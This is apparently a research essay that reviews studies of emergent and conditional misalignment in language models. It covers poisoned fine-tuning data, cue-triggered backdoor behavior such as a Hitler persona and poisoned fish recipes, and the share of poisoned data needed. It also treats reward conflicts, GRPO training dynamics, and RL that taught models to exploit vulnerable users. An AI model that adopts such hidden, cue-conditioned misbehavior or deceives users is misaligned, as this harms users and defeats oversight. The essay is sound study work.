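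The drop to zero is less informative than it looks, because the model also stopped giving the bad advice that the training set taught. If it never learned that narrow behavior, the behavior could not have spread. Nadaf suggests that reckless advice on one subject may itself be part of the persona. This is plausible but hard to distinguish from a general inability to play a bad character.

Adding the subspace to the original model avoids that problem because it involves no training. The result shows that the model has directions that can produce broad misalignment, but not that fine-tuning normally works through them. Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Other changes may cause the rest, or removal after training may just be a weaker intervention.

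All these results come from one model, which had already been through assistant training, so they can't show that the persona dates from pretraining. The teaching control also failed in Nadaf's own runs, where models trained on the teaching version gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for models trained on insecure code.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the persona's origin. They broke down the activations of four open models into features, directions that often correspond to a recognizable idea. Strengthening individual features caused as many as 62% of answers to be misaligned. The web documents most closely linked to these features often contained stories about villains and domination.

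However, fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did. A model may learn about villains from fiction, but changing how the assistant behaves seems to require examples of the assistant acting like a villain.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou et al., 2026) compares fine-tuning on two sets of answers to the same kinds of everyday questions. Answers written in an "evil" character caused much more misalignment than merely wrong answers, which caused almost none. This fits the persona account, but the evil answers were also more openly harmful, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of character from that of content.

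### Doubts about the persona account

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that fine-tuned models were more likely to give harmful answers to questions close to the training data. If fine-tuning simply switched a model to an evil character, harmful answers should be about equally likely on any question that leaves room for one. They measured closeness in the original model's activations, before fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answer averaged −0.73. They grouped prompts and chose the best layer of each network, so individual answers are harder to predict than this suggests.

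Models that Li and colleagues merely instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Changing only the format of the data, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, reduced the effect by 52.5% on average.

Priming also stayed mostly within a theme, and a persona might have similar limits. Fine-tuning could strengthen a malicious character everywhere, but most in situations that resemble the training examples. There may also be more than one such character, since *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* found that different training subjects produced distinct personas.

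Some of the harm may come from losing good behavior rather than gaining a bad character. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a public question site. Even the most upvoted answers caused some misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones. This could be a form of forgetting, in which any narrow training weakens earlier safety training.

The timing also fits poorly with the idea that the general change is the easier one. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code and saved checkpoints along the way. They counted a model as misaligned only if it behaved worse than a copy trained on secure code, which should remove most of the effect of forgetting. Only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both training runs, and three more did in one. The two were among the largest, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters.

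In the models that did become misaligned, the harmful behavior appeared late in training. After eight steps of 128 examples, about 1,000 in all, DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, had learned at least 93% of the coding task and showed no significant misalignment, but its behavior then deteriorated quickly. Stopping just before misalignment appeared preserved an average of 93% of what the model had learned about the task across the seven affected runs.

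If a change of character were the fastest way to lower the loss, it should have shown up earlier. Perhaps it began earlier but was too small to detect. Nadaf found that the first update on insecure code made misaligned answers to other questions slightly more likely than an update on the teaching version did. But an update on ordinary chat made them even more likely, so this is not strong evidence that the change began earlier.

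Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, offer a partial explanation for the delay. In five open models, the rate of unsafe answers on new subjects was closely tied to the rate on the training subject:

Φ⁻¹(rate on new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on training subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal bell curve, and α and β depend on the pair of subjects. In an invented example with α = −1 and β = 0.8, unsafe rates of 10%, 50% and 90% on the training subject correspond to about 2%, 16% and 51% on the new one. The broad effect is easy to miss at first but obvious later. But this pattern would hardly explain why DeepSeek-V3.1 showed so little of the effect after learning nearly the whole task.

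Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the same line. Training only the last three layers lowered β for unsafe behavior, so the behavior spread less for the same amount of learning on the original subject. A narrow solution may therefore be harder to reach with ordinary fine-tuning, but still possible.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the phenomenon is. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. Models trained on insecure code had an average score of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, although they gave more discriminatory answers on other tests. The most susceptible model became misaligned after training on many of the datasets, while one of the newest hardly changed, possibly because the training method modified fewer of its components.

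Domingues and colleagues describe the cause of these broad shifts as contested. Some researchers point to a persona, others to the intent implied by the data, and others to the training process itself. The first two can overlap, since the implied intent may determine the persona. Choosing between the explanations is difficult because researchers have tested each on different models and data.

A rapid change after a few examples can also reflect a superficial feature rather than a change of character. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples at first seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, mainly because of a difference in answer length. Matching the lengths largely eliminated the quick recovery.

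### Does a model already represent "only this episode"?

The mechanism is uncertain, but small datasets seem to change behavior most when they select something the model can already represent, such as a malicious assistant, the 19th century or a famous person. If so, the number of examples needed may depend less on how much behavior changes than on how easily the model's existing representations can produce the change.

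A few reward conflicts could shorten a goal horizon more easily if the model already represented "care only about this episode" as a general trait. It's not clear that models do, but pretraining text includes many short-sighted characters, like gamblers who ignore tomorrow's debts or contractors who finish a job and never think about it again. The default persona may also be fairly close to an assistant that answers the question and moves on, in which case reward conflicts would only have to reinforce it.

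But ordinary stories contain nothing like the boundary of a training episode. The gambler's horizon might be one night and the contractor's several months, and neither depends on when developers update a model's weights. A model that knows a lot about its own training could represent the boundary, but perhaps only as a fact about training rather than as a limit on what to care about.

The teaching control is another reason for caution, because it suggests that training on similar behavior can produce different characters depending on the apparent reason for the behavior. Rewarding a model for admitting a hack could strengthen an honest character, and honest people can care a great deal about the distant future. A lower score for fixing another copy's bug might favor a focused worker or an indifferent colleague. If honesty and staying on task explain the rewards more simply than a short goal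 horizon does, a few conflicts could change behavior broadly without changing the horizon.

A variant of Nadaf's method could test part of this. Researchers could give a model the same text, attributed once to someone who cares only about the current task and once to someone who cares what happens afterwards, then check whether the differences in activations are consistent across subjects. If they are, researchers could then test whether training on reward conflicts moves the model along those directions. If they aren't, there is probably no general short-horizon trait for training on a few conflicts to select.

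## Bad examples diluted with good ones

Training would mix reward conflicts with many ordinary episodes, so it matters what models learn when only a minority of examples are bad. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues studied this in *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026) by fine-tuning models on mixtures of bad and good examples, then asking them questions with and without cues from the bad examples. The models mostly gave harmless answers to ordinary questions but misbehaved on some that resembled the bad examples, a pattern called conditional misalignment.

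### Poisoned fish recipes

Dubiński and colleagues had a language model write recipes for thousands of dishes. Every fish or seafood recipe in the training data contained something dangerous, such as oleander leaves, and every other recipe was safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which poisoned recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data.

They then asked the eight questions from the original insecure-code work in two versions, one ordinary and one about fish or the sea. After training on a set of recipes in which 20% were poisoned, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers about how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. The rate was 8.7% for a user bored on a fishing trip and 1.4% for a seafood dinner party with historical figures, and zero for the ordinary versions of both. The model also did as well on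 a truthfulness test as it had before training.

The paper highlights these three questions out of eight, so the rates are not averages across all eight. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to several ordinary questions even when 10% of the recipes were poisoned, and did so more often as the share rose.

### Insecure code among helpful conversations

The recipes differed in little except the fish, but in a second mixture the bad and good parts had almost nothing in common. The bad part was the insecure code that had caused emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, and the good part was everyday requests with helpful answers from GPT-4.1. The cue was an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, with no mention of security or harm.

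| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No cue, all mixtures up to 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| Python cue, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Python cue, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

These rates don't follow the naive frequency estimate. A mixture with only 10% good conversations kept misalignment on ordinary questions close to zero. With the cue, increasing the share of bad code by a factor of 4.5 raised the misalignment rate by only about an eighth for GPT-4o and two fifths for GPT-4.1. Some misalignment remained even when insecure code made up only 5% of the data.

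The averages rise steadily with the share of bad code, but the rates for individual questions sometimes don't. On some questions, such as one that offers to grant the model a single wish, misalignment under the cue peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. On others, it appeared suddenly above a certain share. To check this, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models instead of three at shares of 20%, 50% and 90%, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. The researchers don't explain the pattern. One possibility is that good examples both discourage bad behavior in general and make it clearer which cue goes with it.

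### Why a conditional rule fits mixed data

Let ε be the share of bad examples. Suppose that behaving badly lowers the loss by s on each bad example and raises it by k on each good one. The average improvement from each of two rules is then

behave badly everywhere: ε × s − (1 − ε) × k

behave badly only when the cue is present: ε × s

The conditional rule is better by (1 − ε) × k, which is positive whenever the data includes any good examples. If s and k are both 1 and 90% of the examples are bad, the general rule lowers the loss by 0.8 and the conditional rule lowers it by 0.9. If only 20% are bad, the general rule raises the loss by 0.6, while the conditional rule still lowers it by 0.2. Without good examples, both rules lower the loss equally, and the model can learn whichever is easier, which Soligo and colleagues found to be the general one.

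A model that misbehaved only when writing code would fit the mixture equally well. But the training data had no ordinary questions in a Python template with good answers, so training did not penalize broad misbehavior when the template was present.

Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, tested this account by supplying such examples. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-7B on bad advice about computer security, law or medicine, either alone or mixed with helpful conversations so that the bad advice made up a tenth of the data. As a cue, they added one sentence before the question, in which the user mentions a related situation, such as changing passwords at work.

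| Training data | Misaligned, no cue | Misaligned, with cue | Bad advice on the trained subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 bad examples | 34% to 38% | 63% to 75% | 91% to 98% |
| 600 bad examples and 5,400 good ones | 1.7% to 2.4% | 11.5% to 22.0% | 83% to 96% |

The last column is the clearest evidence that a model can learn a diluted signal almost completely. With a ninth as many bad examples, and nine good examples for each bad one, the model still gave bad advice on the trained subject most of the time, but the spread to unrelated questions nearly disappeared.

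Mai and Kaczér then took opening sentences from random training requests, such as a user's worry about security alerts, and put them in front of unrelated requests with good answers. When they added these examples to the diluted sets, the misalignment rate with the cue fell to 2.0% to 4.1%. Adding the same number of good examples without the copied sentences left the rate at 7.5% to 18.3%. The model still gave bad advice on the trained subject. This is good evidence that the cue worked because the model had seen it mainly with bad answers.

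The models did not always pick the cue that best separated good from bad, though. When Mai and Kaczér repeated the fish experiment, sea-related cues raised misalignment from 5.4% to 17.8%, but a sentence about cooking raised it to 25.3%, even though four fifths of the recipes were safe. Sentences about everyday situations, added to good examples, also did much of the work of sentences from the bad data. The models seem to have learned a rough association with a kind of situation, which can extend well beyond the examples that created it. (The insecure-code mixture had no such effect on this model, but neither did insecure code on its own.)

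### Good data that strengthens a bad lesson

Adding good examples can even make a model learn the conditional behavior. Clarke and colleagues put the name Michael in 600 requests answered with old bird names, and training on these alone had little effect. They then added 20,000 requests from users with other names, answered with bird names still in use, which reduced the Michael examples to less than 3% of the data. After this training, the models showed a 19th-century persona in 72% and 77% of their answers to Michael, but rarely in answers to anyone else.

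Their explanation is that the old names alone don't reveal whether the persona goes with Michael or with questions about birds. The request for a bird is a larger part of the prompt than the name, so training mostly ties the persona to birds, and it doesn't appear when Michael asks about something else. The added examples show the same request without the persona, which leaves the name as the better predictor. Clarke and colleagues express this with a simple regression model:

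L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

L is the fraction of the behavior that carries over to unrelated questions with the name. The numbers of poisoned and clean examples are n_p and n_c, and q measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to tie the behavior to the task and to the name, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 clean examples of the same task. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3%.

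When Clarke and colleagues kept the dataset size fixed, the conditional behavior peaked at an intermediate share of poisoned examples. Too few taught too little, and too many left no contrast with the good examples. This may partly explain why the effect on some questions was also strongest at intermediate shares of insecure code.

Mixing in good examples isn't always necessary to confine misalignment to a cue, however. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned three open models only on harmful medical advice, with an instruction in every request to put the answer between two tags. Afterward, 12% to 23% of answers to general questions were misaligned when the request included that instruction, compared with 0% to 1% when it didn't. Saxena concludes that having the cue in every bad example is enough.

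That seems to contradict the bird-name result, where bad examples alone taught little even when the cue was present. The type of cue could explain the difference. A name is a small detail, but Saxena's instruction also changed the form of every answer, so a model may have linked it to the bad advice without needing a contrast. With risky financial advice, misalignment was also less confined to the cue, since 6% to 16% of answers were misaligned without the instruction, compared with 21% to 40% with it.

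It is hard to predict which inputs a model will treat as similar to the training examples. One of Saxena's models learned to misbehave when told to start its answer with "it looks like a duck", and misbehaved even more often when told to start with "it quacks like a duck". Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler answers with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Afterward, telling the model never to adopt an unexpected character could also bring out the Hitler persona. A developer who doesn't know which examples were bad would be unlikely to guess such cues.

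### When no cue separates good from bad

If the conditional rule explains these results, a mixture without a useful cue should behave differently. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) made such mixtures from good and bad answers to the same kinds of request. In each run, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples and tested it on ordinary questions. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad.

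At 75% bad code, the model became mildly misaligned in general, whereas GPT-4o showed almost no general misalignment at 90% when the rest of the data was chat. The two groups used different questions and graders, so the exact shares aren't comparable, but the difference is in the direction the conditional account predicts. If nothing in a request shows whether a good or a bad answer will follow, the two kinds of example compete, and the share of each matters a great deal.

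Wang and colleagues also tracked a feature inside the model that responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. It became more active on the test questions with as little as 5% bad data, before the model gave any misaligned answers. A small general change may therefore begin well before it shows in behavior. The tests did not include cues, so we don't know whether the same models would have misbehaved in a more familiar context.

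A different test suggests that general effects can begin at even lower shares of bad data. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added bad medical advice amounting to 1% of an ordinary instruction dataset. They measured honesty by checking whether a model contradicted its own stated beliefs when a prompt gave it a reason to lie. Honesty scores fell by 25% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8% for Llama-3.1-8B compared with the original models, without any cue. The evidence is noisy, since on another test Llama deceived less often after training with 5% bad data than with none. Still, questions designed to detect flagrantly harmful answers could easily miss a modest decline in honesty.

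### Good examples afterwards

The order of training also matters. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o first on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. Afterwards, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. With the Python cue, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it.

The 0.41% rate is about ten of 2,400 answers, from eight questions answered 100 times each in three training runs. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers, so some of the behavior probably remained, but far less than the 22.3% from a mixture with 20% insecure code. The helpful conversations weakened the conditional behavior even though they didn't include its cue. In a mixture, new bad examples can keep restoring the behavior as the good ones weaken it.

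Wang and colleagues reversed most of the misalignment from insecure code with just 35 updates of four examples each. Retraining on secure code lowered the rate of misaligned answers to ordinary questions to 0.1%, and retraining on correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. But the unrelated health advice removed less of the narrow habit of writing insecure code than of the broad misalignment. By the end of retraining, the model that had received health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one that had received secure code.

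### From a tenth of the data to a ten-thousandth

A model may therefore learn a rare signal fully but act on it only in contexts like those it came from. A test on ordinary questions would then miss the effect. But a share of 5% or 10% is not very rare. A reward conflict in one of 10,000 episodes would be 500 times rarer than insecure code at 5%.

Clarke and colleagues tested a lower proportion of bad examples. They trained Qwen3-8B on lists of numbers, some of which came from a copy of the model instructed to use only German, and it learned to answer Michael in German. About 500 of the German copy's lists among 100,000 ordinary ones were enough for the habit to appear, but 400 never were. With 500, adding more ordinary lists weakened the habit once the average batch contained less than one of the German copy's lists, though with 1,500 the habit survived that much dilution. Contrast therefore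 helps only if there are enough examples of the signal. The regression formula does not capture this threshold because it declines smoothly.

The cues were also artificial. Researchers chose them with full knowledge of the bad data, whereas real training data comes from many sources, each with its own style, and the line between good and bad examples may be blurred. All of these mixtures also involved supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers. Dubiński and colleagues tried something closer to reinforcement learning by training GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers that it had itself written when instructed to. Under the same instruction, it then gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of general questions, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's false answers. They also cite a 2025 Anthropic study that did use reinforcement learning, in which safety training on chats removed misalignment from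 chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of the model as an agent.

A confession prompt would be a clear cue, because it looks nothing like a coding task. A model could learn to admit every hack when it gets that prompt and still pursue distant outcomes everywhere else.

Unlike ordinary training episodes, however, the good examples in these mixtures penalized bad behavior outside the cue. If a short and a long goal horizon earn the same reward in ordinary episodes, k in the formula is close to zero, and the conditional rule loses its advantage. Nothing would then confine what the model learns from a reward conflict to cases where the cue is present. The learned behavior might stay confined anyway, as it did in Saxena's models, or it might spread, as happened when OpenAI rewarded a behavior under one condition and it appeared under others.

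## Reinforcement learning on one training problem

Reward conflicts would arise in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts rather than from fixed texts. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a model attempt a single math problem repeatedly, and its accuracy on a standard test doubled.

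The model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model specialized in mathematics. A program gave each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer matched the answer key and 0 if it didn't. After training on one geometry problem, the model solved 73.6% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 36.0% before. Its average over six math benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave almost the same results, 73.6% and 35.9%. (In both cases, the researchers reported the checkpoint that did best on the benchmarks, which flatters the scores a little.)

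Much of the improvement came from correcting the format of the answers. When the researchers rewarded any answer that the program could read, right or wrong, accuracy on MATH500 still reached 65.0%. Wang and colleagues therefore count only 8.6 of the 37.6 points as going beyond format correction. Format correction here includes getting the model to reach an answer at all, since the untrained model often repeated itself at the end of a response and never gave one. A second language model that looked for correct answers anywhere in the text found them in only 35.8% of the untrained model's responses, so most of the responses marked wrong did not contain a correct answer.

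### One problem, two million attempts

One example is not one exposure. Wang and colleagues filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and had the model attempt each copy eight times. They ran this for 2,000 steps:

128 × 8 × 2,000 = 2,048,000 rollouts

Each step included eight weight updates, so the problem contributed to 16,000 updates. A simple backdoor took about 250 poisoned documents.

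Most of the improvement came early, but still after a great many attempts. These are the results for a different problem, about the wind pressure on a sail:

| Step | Rollouts | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 36.0% |
| 20 | 20,480 | 53.8% |
| 60 | 61,440 | 69.8% |
| 500 | 512,000 | 70.4% |
| 1,860 | 1,904,640 | 74.0% |

The problem was also the only one in training, so it was not a rare signal. The experiment shows how little variety in problems a model may need, but not how few exposures it needs or how much other training it can withstand.

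The model wrote a new solution on each attempt, so it learned from many different texts about the same problem. This may be why it took so long to overfit. Its solutions to the sail problem turned into multilingual gibberish mixed with correct calculations only after about 1,400 steps, and even then its answers to test problems remained readable and accurate.

### Transfer to other problems

The sail problem was not especially hard. The original model usually reached the last step, which was to compute the cube root of 2,048 (about 12.7). When Wang and colleagues trained the model on that step alone, it scored only 65.4% on MATH500, about the same as when they trained it with the format reward. Practice at setting up the whole problem seems to have mattered more than practice at the calculation the model had most trouble with.

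Of 14 problems tried one at a time, 12 raised MATH500 accuracy by at least 28 points. A reward for format alone raised it by 29 points, so some of these problems may have taught the model little beyond format.

Training on one problem also improved accuracy in other subjects. The geometry problem raised accuracy from 37.1% to 89.5% in algebra and from 24.2% to 83.9% in number theory. One number theory problem raised number theory accuracy less than a precalculus problem did.

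Some of the improvement transferred outside mathematics. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, training on the geometry problem raised accuracy from 48.0% to 55.8% on the easier part and from 30.2% to 33.4% on the harder part. Training on the 1,209 problems lowered accuracy on the easier part to 42.2% and hardly changed it on the harder part. A follow-up, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), reports gains in physics, chemistry and biology from a single well-chosen math problem.

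Gains of this kind can be misleading. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared four publicly released models before and after reinforcement learning on math. On multiple-choice questions outside math, 82% of the apparent gain disappeared when Lyu counted a stated answer wherever it appeared in the response. The trained models had mostly learned to put their answers where the scoring programs checked for them. Lyu didn't test the one-problem models, but the same effect could account for much of their modest gain on ARC.

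### What did the training consist of?

The training objective had several parts besides the policy gradient, the part that makes rewarded attempts more likely. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, a KL penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting point, and an entropy term encourages varied output. Wang and colleagues trained the model on the sail problem with different combinations:

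| Parts of the objective | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Policy gradient only | 71.8% |
| Policy gradient and weight decay | 71.4% |
| Policy gradient, weight decay and KL penalty | 70.8% |
| All four | 74.8% |
| Weight decay and KL penalty only | 39.0% |
| Entropy term only | 63.4% |

The policy gradient is enough to produce most of the improvement, and weight decay makes almost no difference. Grokking, in which a network suddenly does better on new problems long after memorizing its training data, depends heavily on weight decay, so this result counts against grokking as the explanation.

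In the last row, 20 steps of encouraging varied output, without any reward, raised accuracy by 27 points, although further training soon reduced the output to random text. Wang and colleagues suspect that the 20 steps also corrected the format, but they didn't establish why.

### Abilities the model already had

One problem contains very little mathematics, so the training probably brought out abilities that the model already had. Wang and colleagues favor this explanation, and one of their comparisons supports it well. They put the sail problem and a model-written solution in the prompt, without training. For the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised the six-benchmark average from 22.4% to 37.4%, compared with 40.2% after training on the problem, so the prompt alone produced 84% of the gain from training. For the 1.5B model, it produced 45%.

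The benefit of training on the sail problem also varied widely between models:

| Model | Average before | After one problem | After 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6% | 37.1% | 38.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% |

Models that gained little from one problem also gained little from 1,209, which suggests that the starting model mattered more than the number of problems.

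Research on spurious rewards, which have little or nothing to do with whether an answer is right, strengthens the case. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) replicated the contrast between Qwen and Llama and found that an instruction-tuned Qwen math model gained little.

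Researchers disagree about why random rewards help. One proposal is that clipping, which limits how much an update can change an attempt's probability, favors what the model already tends to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is, so it might be similar to Wang and colleagues' training with the entropy term alone.

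Another proposal is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that spurious rewards push the model to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. This is also a problem for the one-example result, since MATH500 is its main test. On AIME 2025, a contest held after the Qwen2.5 models came out, training on the sail problem raised the 1.5B model's accuracy only from 4.6% to 7.1%, or six more correct answers out of 240. But AIME questions are much harder than MATH500 questions, so the small gain doesn't show that the rest of the improvement on MATH500 came from memorization.

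Contamination can't easily explain all the effects of random rewards, because later work found them in other model families. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The outcome depended sharply on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a math problem, and the same was true of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Neither the rewards nor the random tokens contained any mathematics, so any useful behavior that the training strengthened must have come from the model.

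Reinforcement learning may still do more than activate an ability the model already has. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had an untrained model write solutions to contest problems, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Substituting the untrained model's own first choices in the same places helped much less. Starting each solution with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% of the gain. Training apparently improved a few decisions that the untrained model usually made differently, even if it could already carry out the steps in between.

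### One failure among eight

Wang and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method that compares several attempts at the same prompt. The advantage of attempt i is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose that seven of eight attempts score 1 and one scores 0.

mean = 7/8 = 0.875

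standard deviation = √(0.875 × 0.125) ≈ 0.331

advantage of the failure = (0 − 0.875) / 0.331 ≈ −2.65

advantage of each success = (1 − 0.875) / 0.331 ≈ +0.38

The failure therefore gets seven times as much weight as any one success. In a group with four successes and four failures, every attempt would have an advantage of +1 or −1. An unusual failure has a large effect when it occurs, and the effect grows with the size of the group, since one failure among G attempts has an advantage of −√(G − 1), or about −3.9 for 16 attempts.

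As with the confession prompt, a group teaches nothing if all eight attempts score the same. (Programs usually add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.)

This helps explain why the model's benchmark average kept rising after it had almost mastered its only training problem. Its accuracy on the sail problem was close to 100% before step 100, yet the benchmark average rose by another 3.4 points by step 1,540. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the entropy term, which kept the output varied enough to produce occasional mistakes. At 99.5% accuracy, about five of the 1,024 attempts in a step would fail. At least 123 of the 128 groups would then contribute nothing to the policy gradient, while the others would make the failed answers much less likely.

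The extra weight doesn't make up for rarity. A failure with a small probability q usually occurs alone in its group, so the average push against it is about 2.65 × q per attempt, which is still proportional to how often it happens. A failure that occurs in 1% of attempts gets about 5.6% as much total weight as one that occurs in half of them. A simple count would give 2%, which is too low by a factor of about three.

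### Behavior that the model never tries

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, give the probability that a group contains both good and bad attempts as

P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

where p is the probability of a good attempt and G is the group size. With eight attempts, the probability is 99% if the model succeeds half the time, 7.7% if it fails one time in 100, and 0.8% if it fails one time in 1,000.

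The researchers used GRPO to train models to answer harmful requests safely. In about half of the groups of eight answers, every answer was unsafe, so the rewards provided no training signal. By contrast, *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) found that advantages shrank toward zero most on tasks where nearly every attempt succeeded.

Chen and colleagues also trained the model directly on safe reference answers, to supply the safe responses it didn't produce itself. In their tests on Qwen3-8B, this raised the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 24% to 50%. More reinforcement learning of the same kind would presumably have done little for requests that the model never answered safely.

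Wang and colleagues' experiments with the answer key for the sail problem show the same limit. When the key was set to 929,725, a wrong answer that the model never gave, the model reached 64.4% on MATH500, about the same as with the entropy term alone. Setting the key to 4 did more harm because the model sometimes gave that wrong answer and was rewarded for it. It learned to answer 4 and reached only 57.0% on MATH500.

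The original answer key was also slightly wrong. It gave 12.8, which the model produced in 6.3% of its first attempts, compared with 57.8% for the more accurate 12.7. At 6.3%, about four groups in ten would contain a rewarded attempt. Within 100 steps, the model was giving 12.8 almost every time.

A rare behavior that earns a reward can therefore quickly become common, because each success makes the next one more likely. Removing the last traces of a penalized behavior is harder, because corrections diminish as the behavior becomes rarer.

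Wrong answer keys also provided a rough test of dilution. When Wang and colleagues randomly changed the keys for 60% of the 1,209 problems, the model reached 71.8% on MATH500. With 90% changed, it reached 67.8%. If format correction alone brings the score to 65.0%, then training with only a tenth of the keys correct preserved about a third of the improvement beyond that. One likely reason is that the model seldom gave the altered answers, so most of the problems with wrong keys had no effect on it instead of counteracting the correct ones. But that third amounts to only 14 of the 500 test questions, so the fraction is very uncertain.

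What a model learns from a rare attempt also depends on how developers select attempts for training. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, contrast GRPO with an earlier setup that collected 160 conversations, one per prompt, and trained on only the ten best and ten worst. In that setup, an unlikely harmful strategy could enter training if it scored well once. They argue that GRPO reinforces only what a model consistently produces, because it compares attempts at the same prompt.

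That seems too strong. In their groups of five, a single success would have an advantage of +2, so one lucky attempt could matter a good deal. They also trained models only with GRPO and did not test the other method.

Their experiments do support the broader point that a model has to produce a behavior before reward can strengthen it. In one, a chatbot posing as a therapist earned reward by satisfying simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement for harmful habits. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training learned to give this encouragement, while safety-trained models of the same size gave little or none.

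It is hard to tell in advance which behaviors a model will never try. A safety-trained 4-billion-parameter model showed no sign of exploiting vulnerable users at the start of training, and little changed during the first half. Then the behavior increased sharply, and the model ended up worse than two smaller models. The same uncertainty applies to reward conflicts. A model might never sacrifice reward for a distant outcome during training, and so never be corrected for it, but still be capable of doing so later.

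## OpenAI's goblin metaphors

When Wang and colleagues trained a model on one math problem, rewarding an answer it had rarely given made that answer nearly universal. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar effect in models the company had already released. A reward meant to make ChatGPT sound nerdy also favored answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and the habit spread to conversations where nobody had asked for a nerdy assistant.

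The creatures appeared mostly in metaphors. A user who posted a complaint titled *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* had received lines such as "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast" and "hiding exclusions like little goblins".

### What OpenAI counted

In November 2025, after users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI first checked how often ChatGPT used "goblin" and "gremlin". Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not publish how common either word was before the launch, so these figures don't show how often a typical user would have noticed one.

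The habit became much more obvious with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which added a set of instructions (a system prompt) to their conversations. The "Nerdy" one told the model to be "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy conversations produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

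times as many mentions as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The 2.5% is a share of the answers users received in production. OpenAI has not published the share of training episodes that used the Nerdy prompt, which could have been much higher or lower, so we can't tell from this case whether the reward had more influence than the naive frequency estimate would predict.

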